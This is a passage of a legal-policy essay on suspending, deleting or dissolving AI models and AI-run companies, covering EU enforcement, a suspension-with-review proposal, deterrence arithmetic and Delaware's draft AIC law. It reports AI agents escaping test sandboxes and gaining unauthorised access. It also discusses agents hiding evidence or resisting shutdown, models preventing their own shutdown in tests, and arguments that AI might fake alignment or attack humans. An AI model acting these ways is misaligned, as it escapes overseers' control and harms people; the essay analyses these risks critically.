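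Those incidents happened during tests that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said it was still assessing the companies' replies. It does not appear to have made any developer withdraw a model so far.

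It may not be able to do so over these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and several lawyers doubt that the Act covers what happened. People familiar with the Commission's thinking believe it could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk. Even if they are right, withdrawal would not address the danger directly, because a developer can withdraw a model from every European customer and still run it in its own laboratory.

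The power is also poorly suited to AI-run companies. Article 93 applies to the developer of a model, and one letting agency's fraud would hardly justify taking that model away from every business in Europe. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, explains that in July 2026 the EU gave the Commission direct supervision of finished AI systems that run on their maker's own model or form part of very large online platforms. Marlow is a small company with a rented model, so it would fall outside both groups.

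### Alexander and Simon's case for suspension

A withdrawn model still exists, and some writers consider this an advantage. Alexander and Simon propose a mandatory off-switch for AI systems that have fundamental rights, and argue that it is defensible because it would suspend a system rather than delete it. They don't think today's language models qualify for such rights.

They begin by assuming that an AI person would have a right to continued existence, much as a human has a right to life. This right would protect the system from permanent deletion and let it keep a persistent state and a single identity. Suspension preserves the weights and state, so a suspended system keeps everything the right protects but loses its liberty, the freedom to be active in the world.

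Governments routinely quarantine people with infectious diseases, hold suspects before trial and commit some people with dangerous mental illnesses to hospital. The law allows these restrictions on liberty if the authorities follow a fair procedure and the restriction is proportionate to the danger. Alexander and Simon conclude that a state could suspend a dangerous AI person under the same conditions. They think suspension is easier to justify than detention because a prisoner experiences the sentence and grows older, while a suspended system experiences nothing.

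Deletion is harder to justify than suspension because proportionality requires the least restrictive measure that will achieve the aim. If suspension protects the public, deletion goes further than necessary. Alexander and Simon expect the law to permit suspension in almost every situation that matters for safety, and think it may be enough. They accept that deletion could be a punishment for grave crimes, but only after a trial and under the standards that apply to the death penalty.

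The software in an AI-run company has no right to exist under current law. But the company owns property, and the US Constitution forbids the government to take property, life or liberty without due process. So if a court can protect the public by blocking access to an agent's memory, it needs a further reason to destroy that memory, which the company's owners or creditors may want back.

### The review procedure they propose

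Alexander and Simon use the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 US Supreme Court decision, to decide how much procedure a suspension requires. Under this test, a court weighs the private interest at stake, the government's interest, and the risk of a mistake, including how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk. In *Mathews*, the government had stopped a man's disability benefits. The Court held that officials could stop the payments before holding a full hearing, partly because they could repay him if they were wrong. A reversible decision may therefore need less procedure beforehand.

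In Alexander and Simon's proposal, a specialised AI without rights of its own would monitor AI persons for signs of danger. Alexander and Simon suggest using Scientist AI, a design for a system that understands the world but does not pursue goals in it. AI persons would also promise to report themselves if they noticed they were developing dangerous goals. If the warning signs reached a set level, the monitor would suspend that AI person, and a board of humans and AI persons would decide whether to restart it.

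A suspended system cannot argue its own case, so each AI person would name a representative in advance, and the government would keep a register of these representatives. If the board confirmed the suspension, it would have to review the case regularly. The government might have to justify each extension, for instance by showing that no new technique could make the system safe without damaging its autonomy. Some systems might undergo compulsory retraining, which the authors compare to court-ordered psychiatric treatment. If a system had already done serious harm, a trial with a higher standard of proof would follow the initial suspension.

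Alexander and Simon acknowledge that suspending a system because of what it will probably do may be the most controversial part of this plan. American law has some precedents, such as statutes that let states confine sexual offenders beyond their sentences because they are likely to reoffend. But critics have long objected to these laws, and nobody yet knows how accurately a monitor could predict what an AI system will do.

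### Developers' promises to keep retired models

Alexander and Simon cite Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as evidence that suspension is practical. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It did so partly because the models' welfare might matter. No other large developer seems to have made a similar public promise.

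The promise shows that a company can afford to store old models, but it falls short of suspension as Alexander and Simon define it, which requires keeping both a system's weights and its state. Anthropic promised to keep weights, but the instructions and memory that make up a particular agent usually belong to a customer. If Marlow had run on Claude, the weights it shared with every other customer would survive whatever happened to Marlow, but the promise would not preserve Marlow's agent.

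It would also give the least protection when a developer is dissolved, because the weights would then pass to a receiver, who might sell them to the highest bidder or let the storage contract lapse. A state that wanted retired models to stay safe and intact would need a custodian that could outlast the developer.

### Theft, endless storage and custodians who disobey

A stored model is a file that somebody could steal or restart. Alexander and Simon do not discuss this risk, although they accept that keeping dangerous systems instead of deleting them may leave "a modicum of risk". If the chance of theft were 0.5 per cent a year, it would be about 9.5 per cent over twenty years. Custodians could reduce it by encrypting the file, keeping it off any network, and dividing the key among several institutions so that no single employee could open it. An agent's instructions and memory need the same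 protection.

If Marlow's owner has a spare copy at home, neither suspension nor deletion will stop the fraud, and the official copy adds little danger. Suspension works best on a robot that carries its whole memory in its own hardware and has no backup, which is the kind of machine Alexander and Simon consider easiest to recognise as an individual. Few AI-run companies are likely to depend on such a robot.

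Suspension could also last forever. Alexander and Simon concede that permanent suspension is equivalent to deletion, and they respond by proposing periodic reviews at which the government must justify continuing the suspension. But a government acting in good faith could win every review if nobody ever discovered how to make the system safe. They suggest that the government might have to spend a certain amount each year looking for a solution. That would give the system a better chance of being restarted, though a legislature could cut the budget and the suspended system would have no vote with which to oppose the cut.

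For ordinary companies, even a short suspension can be permanent in effect. An AI system that runs a business would probably also lose future opportunities while suspended, although Alexander and Simon write that a suspended system does not surrender them. Their claim may be true of a system with no deadlines. But if a court suspends an honest AI letting agent in June and releases it in September, the agent will remember everything but will have lost the summer's bookings and probably many of its landlords. Arthur Andersen's clients did not return when the Supreme Court reversed its conviction, and an AI-run company's clients might not either.

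Finally, somebody has to carry out the suspension. In Alexander and Simon's plan the state controls the switch, but in an AI-run company the owner often controls the server and earns money while the agent runs. An owner who would ignore an order to delete the agent would probably ignore an order to suspend it. Alexander and Simon argue that an AI system has less reason to resist if the law guarantees its survival, but that guarantee does not restrain a human owner who wants the income. A cloud supplier would be a more dependable custodian because it has less to gain from one customer's fraud, though it can suspend only agents that run on its machines.

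### What a fair termination order requires

Whether or not software has rights, an order to end it can ruin an innocent owner, leave customers without a service and destroy creditors' property. Under the rule of law, the authority must therefore give notice, produce evidence, let an independent body decide the case, allow an appeal and do no more than the danger requires. Several of these requirements are harder to meet with software.

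Notice is the most awkward procedural protection to provide. A company needs to know the accusation to answer it, but an agent that learns of a hearing could copy itself elsewhere before the hearing takes place. American courts have a similar problem with people who might hide money or destroy documents. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without telling the other side, but it normally expires within fourteen days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period without the other side's consent. A court could likewise suspend an agent first and hear the company within two weeks.

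The authority would then have to prove which agent did the harm and whether the fault lay in its model, its instructions or its memory. Suspension preserves the evidence needed to prove this, which deletion destroys. Marlow's memory, for example, could contain the only complete list of the people it had defrauded. If a court deleted that memory too early, those people would be harder to compensate.

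The FTC and the European Commission only partly meet the requirement of an independent decision. Most FTC deletion orders came from settlements, so no judge tested whether deletion was justified, though a judge did have to approve the Rite Aid settlement. The European Commission both investigates developers and decides their cases, though developers can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. That process may be acceptable for withdrawal, which the Commission can undo, but it would be a poor way to decide on deletion, because a successful appeal achieves little if the software no longer exists. A court should therefore postpone any deletion until all appeals are over.

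Officials can justify a reversible order on weaker evidence than an irreversible one. Suppose they suspect that the agent running an online pharmacy is approving dangerous prescriptions. If they are right, it will do $20 million of harm unless they stop it. If they are wrong, suspending it for two months will cost the company $1 million, while deleting it will cost $20 million, because the company will have to rebuild years of instructions and records. Officials who compare expected losses should suspend the agent if they think the chance that it is dangerous is above about 5 per cent, but would need to be at least 50 per cent sure if deletion were the only option.

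Once the agent is suspended, deleting it would only remove the remaining risk that someone will steal or restart it. If the chance of theft is 0.5 per cent a year, the expected harm from theft of a dangerous agent is $100,000 in the first year. To justify deletion for that reason, officials would have to be 99.5 per cent sure that the agent is dangerous, or about 91 per cent sure if they expected to store it for twenty years. This supports Alexander and Simon's view that deletion is rarely proportionate, at least for an agent that can do only moderate harm.

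The result changes if a thief could do much more damage. If the system could cause $2 billion of harm, a 9.5 per cent chance of theft would outweigh the $20 million loss from a mistaken deletion even if officials were only about 10 per cent sure that the system was dangerous. Suspension is therefore least convincing as a substitute for deletion when the system is most dangerous, which is the case that worries advocates of an off-switch. Alexander and Simon could fairly object that no sum of money represents the loss of a person with a right to exist. But the stored file could still be stolen, so their argument depends on a custodian who can guard it well.

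Under the 5 per cent threshold for suspension, officials could suspend twenty agents that each had a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, and about nineteen of them would be harmless. The owners would bear the cost of those mistakes, and a small company might not survive one. American law deals with a similar problem in psychiatric commitment, where a state needs clear and convincing evidence to confine someone indefinitely but can usually hold a person for a few days on much less. A court could likewise allow a brief suspension of software on suspicion and require stronger evidence for each extension.

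## Whether the threat of termination deters an AI-run company

Orders to suspend or delete software usually come after it has done harm. According to premise 5, the threat of termination can also prevent harm, because whoever or whatever runs the company will behave better to avoid it.

### Deterrence in companies run by people

The threat of dissolution can deter the people who run a company because they have something to lose, such as their investment, their job or, if prosecutors also charge them, their liberty. *No Soul to Damn* (Coffee, 1981) explains why penalties on companies are often poor deterrents. Its title comes from a remark attributed to Lord Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor of England, that a corporation has no conscience because it has no soul to damn and no body to kick.

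A fine may fail to deter a company that has too little money to pay it. Coffee imagines a company worth $10 million that could gain $1 million from a crime with an 8 per cent chance of detection. The fine would have to exceed $12.5 million to outweigh the gain, which is more than the company has. Coffee calls this the deterrence trap.

Managers also have interests of their own. A manager who misses this year's sales target may lose the job within months, whereas a prosecution might come years later, after the manager has moved on, so the manager may take a risk that is foolish for the company. A fine large enough to hurt the company also falls partly on workers and customers who did nothing wrong. Diamantis (2018) argues in *Clockwork Corporations* that this is one reason prosecutors punish companies too little.

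Coffee concludes that the law should punish the company as well as the individuals, because a company that loses only a manager can hire another and put the same pressure on the replacement. To avoid the trap, Coffee considers an "equity fine", under which the company issues new shares to a fund for victims. The workers would keep their jobs, and the fund could collect more than the company has in cash because the price of a share reflects expected profits. But shares in an AI-run company would be worth little if its owners could move the agent and the customers to another company the next day.

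The evidence on what deters corporate crime is mixed. In *What Works?* (2016), Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues combined 58 studies to estimate the average effects of laws, punishment, regulatory measures such as inspections, and combinations of these. Single measures, including punishment, mostly had small or inconsistent effects. Combinations deterred more reliably, and regular inspections looked promising when officials also advised companies on how to comply. These averages are rough because few of the studies were experiments and inspections can uncover offences as well as prevent them. Courts dissolve companies for wrongdoing too rarely for anyone to have measured the deterrent effect of dissolution in the same way.

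Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) examined the threat of bad publicity, using press releases that the US workplace safety regulator issued when a penalty exceeded a cut-off. Johnson compared penalties just above and just below the cut-off and found that one press release improved compliance at similar workplaces nearby as much as 210 inspections would have. Employers seem to have mainly feared how their own workers would react, but an AI-run company may have no workers.

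Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, examined a 1998 US Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies more protection from paying to clean up their subsidiaries' pollution. Those subsidiaries then released 5 to 9 per cent more toxic pollution, apparently because they invested less in preventing it. The people who run companies respond to what they stand to lose, and they took less care when the law reduced it.

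### The arithmetic of a limited loss

In the simplest economic model, breaking the law is worthwhile when the gain is greater than the chance of detection multiplied by the resulting loss. A limited company cannot lose more than it owns, which leads to what the legal economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Someone who cannot pay for all the harm they might do has too little reason to prevent it.

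Suppose an AI-run company has $2 million in capital and could gain $10 million from a fraud, with a 50 per cent chance of detection. If the owners have already taken out the gain and no court recovers it, detection costs the company $2 million. The expected loss is $1 million, so the fraud yields $9 million on average. Even certain detection would leave a profit of $8 million. Raising the maximum fine from $20 million to $200 million would not change these figures, because the company could not pay either amount.

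The same fraud can have very different results under other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Loss on detection | Average result of the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million in capital, gain already taken out | $2 million | $9 million profit |
| $2 million in capital, court recovers the gain | $12 million | $4 million profit |
| $25 million in capital, gain already taken out | $25 million | $2.5 million loss |
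| $2 million in capital, gain already taken out, controlling owner may go to prison | $22 million | $1 million loss |
| Spare company with $10,000 in capital, gain already taken out | $10,000 | Almost $10 million profit |

The prison row is based on the assumptions that the owner would give up $40 million to stay free and that prosecutors win a conviction in half of the cases they detect. In the row where the court recovers the gain, the fraud would stop being profitable only if the chance of detection rose above 83 per cent.

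Dissolution adds to these losses only if the business is worth more than the capital in it. Suppose the company also has loyal customers and a good name, which should bring in future profits worth $20 million today. If it were caught and dissolved, it would then lose $22 million, so the expected loss would be $11 million and the fraud would no longer pay. The threat of dissolution is therefore strongest against a company with a profitable honest business that it cannot move elsewhere, and weaker against one that exists only for the fraud and has no such business to lose.

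### Adding a human, more capital or a spare company

Imprisonment avoids the limit on losses, because even a person with no money can go to prison. But prosecutors usually have to prove that the person knew about the fraud, and an owner who tells an agent to raise profits without ever asking how may not know about it. If prosecutors could get a conviction in only one in ten detected cases, the expected cost of prison would fall from $10 million to $2 million, and the fraud would again be worth $7 million.

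Argentina's bill for companies run by AI agents would expose humans to some of this risk. It requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, according to *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026). This follows the existing pattern. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that responsibility for corporations "ultimately remains tethered to identifiable humans". But even with unlimited liability, a promoter can lose only what they own, so one with $50,000 in savings would add just $25,000 to the expected loss.

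A larger capital requirement works even if no human is guilty. In this example the company would need more than $20 million, or more than $10 million if a court could also recover the gain. Chesterman recommends requiring financial security for the harm that AI systems might do, and some evidence from the oil and gas industry suggests that such rules work. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a Texas rule that made producers insure against the environmental damage they might leave behind. Small producers did less damage but also produced less, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. A $20 million requirement for every AI-run company would probably also reduce what small companies produce, because many honest ones could not meet it.

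In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) instead proposes putting each AI-run company under a human-controlled holding company that is ultimately liable for it. Victims could then collect from two companies, but the owners could leave both with almost no assets, so the design needs its own capital requirement to deter anyone.

Spare companies undermine all these measures. *Human Indignity* (2018) describes a "suicidal corporation", which another company creates to achieve an illegal goal and which then ceases to exist. A capital requirement would prevent this only if every new company had to meet it. Owners could also split the $10 million fraud among twenty companies that each gain $500,000, each of which might be too small to attract attention.

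### Whether an AI agent would respond

The arithmetic matters only if whoever runs the company acts on it, and LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, doubted that software would. LoPucki thought companies controlled by an algorithm without any human participation would be "impossible to punish" because they have no bodies to imprison, have no need to fear death or capture, and can readily copy or sacrifice themselves. LoPucki therefore expected their greatest advantage over human-run companies to be in crime.

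Dissolution would not do much to deter their creators either. Someone who launches such a company sets its goals but does not own or control it afterwards, so dissolving it takes from that person only the money it might have paid out later. LoPucki suggests that people might launch one to finance terrorism, harass their opponents or spend their fortune as they wished after their death. Cost was still an obstacle in 2018, when LoPucki estimated that a supercomputer able to run a copy of Watson, IBM's question-answering system, might cost $500,000 to $1 million. A small business can now rent a far more capable model for a monthly fee.

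Arbel and colleagues reply that deterrence requires only a penalty that takes away resources the agent needs, not fear. The agent need not respect the law for its own sake, as long as it knows about the penalty and plans around it. Agents already plan around other obstacles, for example by moving work to the cloud when a local machine is too slow. To persuade sceptics, they built an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the legal payoffs change. This is modest evidence, because working out legal risks while running a business is probably harder than the task a model faces in a simulation.

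According to Markovic, Hoel and Aguirre argue that a machine corporation can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine. A competitor run by people must also consider the chance that someone will go to prison.

These positions are closer than they look, because both treat the AI as something that weighs costs against benefits. Such an agent would refrain from the $10 million fraud if it stood to lose $22 million, and commit it if it stood to lose $2 million. Arbel and colleagues are right that a penalty can deter it, and Hoel and Aguirre are right that it would treat a small penalty as a cost of doing business. The two sides disagree about how much an AI-run company will have to lose.

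Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp to have a lot to lose, because a successful one would grow richer and have more to protect. They favour limited liability for the human owners, because punishing an owner who could not have prevented the harm deters nobody. They make an exception to limited liability for A-corps with too little capital, but the New York taxi ruling of 1966 suggests that this might be hard to enforce. Hoel and Aguirre instead expect a machine corporation to have little left to lose, because it can move its assets to sister companies before regulators reach them.

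Deterrence also depends on the agent's time horizon. If an owner tells an agent to sell as many festival tickets as it can by Saturday, dissolving the company a year later does not affect that goal, even if the company was rich. An agent told to build a business over ten years has much more reason to protect it. Since owners write these instructions, an owner who wanted an agent that the law could not deter might only have to give it short tasks.

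The chance of detection is uncertain too. Hoel and Aguirre expect prosecutors to struggle to prove guilt, because a company's guilt often depends on what its employees intended. Evidence of a machine corporation's intentions would lie in reasoning logs that could run to millions or billions of documents, some perhaps unreadable to people. An A-corp's signed records would make it easier to prove which agent authorised a payment, but not why it did so.

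People often obey the law out of conscience, habit or fear of disgrace, even when they would gain by breaking it. Lemley and Casey point out in *Remedies for Robots* that legal remedies can express moral judgment as well as impose costs, and that this purpose is hard to achieve when the wrongdoer is a robot. An agent that only weighed costs and benefits would lack the restraints that people have. Developers do train models to refuse to help with crimes, and that training may restrain an agent even when its calculations favour a crime. But the training would have this effect whether or not a court could dissolve the company, so an agent's good behaviour is not in itself evidence for premise 5.

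### Whether the threat could backfire

Severe threats can make conduct worse. A company that already expects a court to dissolve it has nothing more to lose by committing a second offence or destroying the evidence of the first. A law that punished every offence with dissolution would remove the incentive to stop at a lesser offence, which economists call marginal deterrence.

An agent that faces termination may also have a reason to resist or hide. Suppose dissolution would cost its company $22 million, and the agent could spend $1 million trying to hide everything, with a 30 per cent chance of success. The attempt would be worth $6.6 million on average, so a purely calculating agent would make it. If the court threatened a $3 million fine instead, the attempt would be worth only $900,000, less than it costs. In tests, some AI models have acted to prevent their own shutdown, although how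 often depends heavily on the model and its instructions.

*Against Coercion* (2026) makes a broader version of this argument. It predicts that AI systems with real agency will fake agreement with human values and plot a takeover if people force those values on them while denying them rights. It proposes giving such systems legal personhood, including a right to modify themselves. That right would make it even harder for a court to be sure it was punishing the agent that committed the offence.

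Salib and Goldstein make a more detailed case for AI rights, based on game theory. They begin with an AI system whose goals conflict with human ones. Humans own everything it produces and can switch it off or retrain it, so it gains little from not attacking them. Humans can work this out, so they have reason to attack first.

Suppose each side gets a payoff of 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1 instead of 3.

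Salib and Goldstein would change the payoffs by letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. If future trade then added 5 to each side's payoff from peace, that payoff would rise to 8, while attacking a peaceful partner would still bring only 4. They think a promise not to switch AI systems off would achieve less, because humans could break it whenever that suited them, while trade gives both sides a continuing reason to cooperate.

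In this example, rights make peace possible but do not guarantee it. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since it gets 1 instead of 0. The argument also weakens as AI systems become more powerful, because a system that could seize something worth 20 would not settle for 8. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, opposes such rights altogether, arguing that they "inherently mean loss of control", and warns that an AI running a company would inherit the company's rights, including the right to spend money on elections.

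Applied to dissolution, Salib and Goldstein's argument implies that control of a company's property has two effects on an agent. It gives the agent something to lose, without which the threat could not deter it, but also a reason to spend money on keeping the property. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether obeying the law is a reliable way to keep the property. If courts dissolve only companies that have committed serious offences, an honest agent gains nothing by hiding. But officials might make mistakes, or AI-run companies might become unpopular. If an innocent company therefore had a 10 per cent chance of dissolution each year, one worth $22 million would have an expected loss of $2.2 million a year however well it behaved, and an escape plan that worked half the time would be worth $1.1 million a year to an honest agent.

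## A draft law for AI-run companies, tested against the known evasions

Delaware's draft law for AI-run companies would make dissolution much quicker than it is for ordinary companies. A single official could order it on suspicion, without going to court. If the power to dissolve a company is enough to hold an AI-run business to account, it should work under this law.

The draft began with a 2025 resolution of the Delaware legislature. The resolution opened a path to a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which officials exempt selected firms from some rules and watch the results, but the sandbox itself would need legislation (Delaware News, *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative*, 2025). A subcommittee of the state's AI commission then worked on a framework while Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez formed a separate group to study its structure (Delaware Artificial Intelligence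 Commission, 2025).

The Delaware House of Representatives draft is dated 2 June 2026. Its Chapter 80 would set up the sandbox for 30 months, and its Chapter 81 would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. The whole act would expire three years after enactment. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported that no legislator had introduced the draft by 19 November, and Spotlight Delaware expects the legislature to take it up in 2027. Because the draft imposes a tax, it needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house.

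### How a fraudster would form an AIC

Suppose Rees wants an AI agent to run a business that sells used ovens to restaurants. Section 8005 admits only entities organised under Delaware law to the sandbox, and the definitions exclude individuals, so Rees forms Tarn Holdings LLC, which then applies.

The application must disclose past convictions, judgments, investigations and sanctions for Tarn Holdings and its "key personnel". It must include proof of capital and a plan for closing the business. Tarn Holdings must also swear that it has "the technical and operational ability to terminate" its agent at the end of the trial, or sooner if officials suspend it.

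The Secretary of State, or someone the Secretary designates, reviews the application within ten business days. A committee normally decides within 30 days of the filing. The Secretary chairs the committee, and its ten voting members include the Attorney General and the Chief Justice. Nobody can appeal its decision.

Once the committee approves, Tarn Holdings files a certificate of formation for Tarn Supply AIC and becomes its only member, or owner. Under section 81-201, the certificate gives the company's name, owner, registered office, registered agent and purpose, and states that an AI agent manages it. It may contain nothing else, so the public record does not identify the AI agent. A separate operating agreement must summarise the AI agent's "structure, abilities, and training", but the owner can change all three without amending the agreement if the summary stays correct.

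The owner must also put in cash. The draft leaves the minimum to the Secretary of State. Suppose the Secretary sets it at $100,000 and Tarn Holdings contributes $150,000.

Before dealing with a customer, Tarn Supply must disclose its owner's contact details and registration number, when the trial ends, where to complain, and that Delaware does not endorse it. Section 8007 restricts the trial to customers that are entities, so Tarn Supply can sell to a restaurant company but not to a private individual. This rule would have kept out Marlow Stays, the letting company that cheated holidaymakers.

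### From the fraud to the dissolution order

Rees tells the agent to bring in as many deposits as possible and never asks how. Over four months the agent collects $15,000 from each of 60 restaurants for ovens that do not exist, a total of $900,000. It pays $600,000 of this to Tarn Data LLC, another of Rees's companies, for software services worth almost nothing. Tarn Supply has $450,000 left.

The restaurants complain to the Secretary of State. Under section 8009 the Secretary can immediately suspend Tarn Holdings from the sandbox and order Tarn Supply dissolved. The Secretary needs only "reasonable grounds to believe" that Tarn Holdings has broken the law, is breaking it or is about to. Conduct "contrary to public policy" is also enough. The Secretary could therefore act on the day the complaints arrive, whereas Delaware took thirteen months to dissolve Paul Manafort's shell companies.

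Tarn Holdings can appeal against the suspension to the committee, but the Secretary chairs the committee and appoints two of its members. The draft provides no appeal against the dissolution order itself. Sections 8004 and 8009 exclude judicial review under the state's Administrative Procedures Act, and under section 8009 the committee's own suspensions are also not "otherwise appealable". Tarn Holdings could probably still claim in federal court that Delaware had violated the US Constitution, but the draft lacks the independent review that a fair termination order requires.

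In their July article, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez described a milder arrangement, in which officials would "ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve" an AIC, but did not mention that the Secretary could order dissolution alone. The June draft provides for the court process as a second route, in section 81-601. The Secretary, the Attorney General or a creditor can ask the court to dissolve an AIC for cause, such as too little capital or unlawful activities, and the court can choose a different remedy. Allowing creditors to apply is an improvement on section 284, under which only the Attorney General can ask.

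The Secretary's power is close to the discretion that Alexander and Simon believe states already have over companies, and it secures premise 1 for AICs. Section 81-901 also lets the legislature amend or repeal the law for existing AICs, so an owner could not easily argue, as Dartmouth College did, that the charter was a contract the state had no right to change. Premises 2 and 4 depend on what happens after the order.

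### The owner conducts the winding up

Under Section 81-602, the owner of a dissolved AIC winds it up, so Tarn Holdings gathers the assets, judges the claims and sells the property. It may keep the business running for a reasonable time to get a better price. The Court of Chancery can appoint a receiver for cause, and a fraud on this scale should be cause enough. But somebody has to ask the court to do so, and until it acts, Rees controls the records and the bank account.

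If the 60 restaurants shared the remaining $450,000, each would recover half of its deposit. But under the draft, Tarn Holdings can write to the restaurants, give them 120 days to claim, and then reject their claims. A restaurant that does not sue within 90 days of the rejection loses its claim against the company. By dealing with Tarn Supply after receiving the required disclosures, the restaurants also agreed to sue only in Delaware's Court of Chancery. Many owners would not hire a Delaware lawyer to recover $15,000.

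Suppose Tarn Holdings rejects every claim, and 26 restaurants sue, win and recover $390,000 between them. The other 34 get nothing, and under section 81-606 the remaining $60,000, less costs, goes to Tarn Holdings. The owner profits from every victim who gives up, which is a good reason not to let it judge the claims.

Restaurants that never received a letter can sue within three years of a newspaper notice. Under section 81-604, they can recover from the owner only what it received after the dissolution, here at most $60,000. The $600,000 went to Tarn Data before the dissolution, so the restaurants would have to use fraudulent transfer law to recover it.

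The draft's time limits are also poorly matched. The owner must keep its records for only two years after leaving the sandbox, so it could destroy evidence while some restaurants still had time to sue. The act could also expire before the three years were over. Courts might preserve the claims anyway, but the draft should do so explicitly.

When the winding up is complete, Tarn Holdings files a certificate of cancellation, which gives the company's name and formation date and declares the company cancelled. Tarn Holdings does not have to certify that anyone has stopped the agent.

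### How the agent could return

The oath in section 8005 concerns the ability to terminate the agent, but no section of the Delaware House of Representatives draft expressly requires the owner to use that ability when the Secretary dissolves the company. A court might infer the duty, because the applicant must have a plan for ending the trial and emergency measures to stop unauthorised activity. Even so, the draft never defines termination, so Rees could stop the running program, keep a copy of its instructions and memory, and claim to have complied. The draft does not mention model weights or require anyone to delete them.

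Section 8010 even requires Tarn Holdings to keep much of what a new agent would need, because the company must retain everything the agent received or produced in the ordinary course of business. Investigators need these records, but the records also contain the restaurants' details and the excuses that kept them waiting. A receiver or public custodian could hold the records more safely than Rees.

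Rees might avoid dissolution by replacing the agent. If an AIC loses its AI manager, section 81-301 gives the owner 30 days to appoint another. Rees could answer the first complaints by announcing that a new agent had taken over, but give it the old one's memory. The draft contains no test of whether the new agent is really different. The Secretary could still dissolve the company for what had already happened, but might be reluctant if the owner seemed to have fixed the problem.

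If the company does end, Rees could apply for another AIC. If Tarn Holdings applied again, it would have to disclose its suspension, and the committee would presumably refuse it. A new applicant with Rees among its key personnel would have to disclose any action against Rees, but the Secretary's order is against Tarn Holdings, and the draft does not define key personnel. It also does not expressly require applicants to name their ultimate owners, so a brother of Rees could form the applicant without mentioning Rees. The draft requires an oath about the ability to terminate the agent, but does not expressly require one about past sanctions.

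Rees could more simply form an ordinary LLC and run the agent there. The draft does not require AI-run businesses to become AICs, and an LLC also shields its owners from its debts. A human could be the manager in name and leave every decision to the software. Businesses roughly like this already exist. Quinn describes Andon Market, a small San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026, where an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires the staff. After the dissolution, Rees would lose the AIC's regulatory exemptions but could keep selling nonexistent ovens, now to individuals as well.

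### What the draft guards against

The draft handles some problems well. An AIC cannot exist without an owner. If its owner dies, dissolves or goes bankrupt, the AIC loses its member, and section 81-601 dissolves it. The ownerless businesses that LoPucki feared, and the agent that keeps earning for years after its owner's death, could not take this form. An owner who sells an AIC must sell all of it and record the buyer's name, or the sale is void. The buyer also takes on the seller's obligations. But inside the sandbox the named owner is always another entity, so Rees could sell Tarn Holdings itself without changing Tarn Supply's record.

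An AIC may not own another AIC, which blocks the simplest version of the "suicidal corporation" in *Human Indignity*. The rule does not clearly prevent an AIC from owning an ordinary LLC that owns a second AIC, although the committee might notice the connection when the LLC applied.

Read literally, the capital rules come close to making the owner guarantee an AIC's debts. The AIC's assets must exceed its debts plus the minimum capital, and section 81-402 requires the owner to contribute more if they do not. After the payment to Tarn Data, Tarn Supply has $450,000 but would need more than $1 million, so Tarn Holdings owes it over $550,000. Section 81-403 lets the restaurants enforce that debt on Tarn Supply's behalf. But section 81-303 protects the owner from the AIC's debts, even "by way of contribution", and a court would have to reconcile that protection with the capital rules.

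Tarn Holdings may have no money by then. It had to prove it was adequately capitalised when it applied, but the draft doesn't restrict what it later pays to Rees. The limit on payouts has a similar gap. It covers transfers from an AIC to its member, so it would stop Tarn Supply from paying the $600,000 to Tarn Holdings, but not to a sister company. The drafters could close this gap by extending the limit to payments to any company under the same control.

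The owner also loses its protection if it used the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law", which the draft defines to include conduct the wrongdoer should have known was illegal. The restaurants could argue that Tarn Holdings should have asked where so many deposits were coming from. Under section 81-103, an AI agent is presumed to intend the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its acts, so the restaurants would not need to search millions of pages of reasoning logs to prove what the agent intended. The presumption is a sensible answer to one of Hoel and Aguirre's worries about evidence. But the liability falls on Tarn Holdings, and the restaurants would still need a separate legal basis for reaching Rees's own money.

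Hoel and Aguirre's scenario of thousands of companies shielding one another could hardly arise inside the sandbox. Each AIC needs its own application, committee decision and capital, none of which an ordinary LLC needs. At $100,000 each, a thousand AICs would need $100 million in cash or similar assets.

The protection may also be temporary. Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting in June that "we want to be able to exit the AIC Act out of the sandbox" if the trial goes well, according to Spotlight Delaware. If only Chapter 81 became permanent, the rules on ownership and capital would remain in force. The committee's review, the disclosure of past sanctions, the oath about termination and the Secretary's power of immediate dissolution are in Chapter 80, so they would lapse unless legislators moved them into Chapter 81.

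### The sponsors' case and the critics

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI agents will do business whether or not the law provides for them, so prohibition would fail. They think a legal form makes an agent's conduct visible and traceable, and they warn that if the United States does not offer one, the activity "will migrate offshore", beyond the reach of any court. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, told its members that agents are already making transactions and that no party is clearly accountable when something goes wrong.

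This is a good argument from the customer's side. A restaurant that deals with Tarn Supply knows who its owner is, where to complain and which court to use. It would know much less about an anonymous program that took payment in cryptocurrency.

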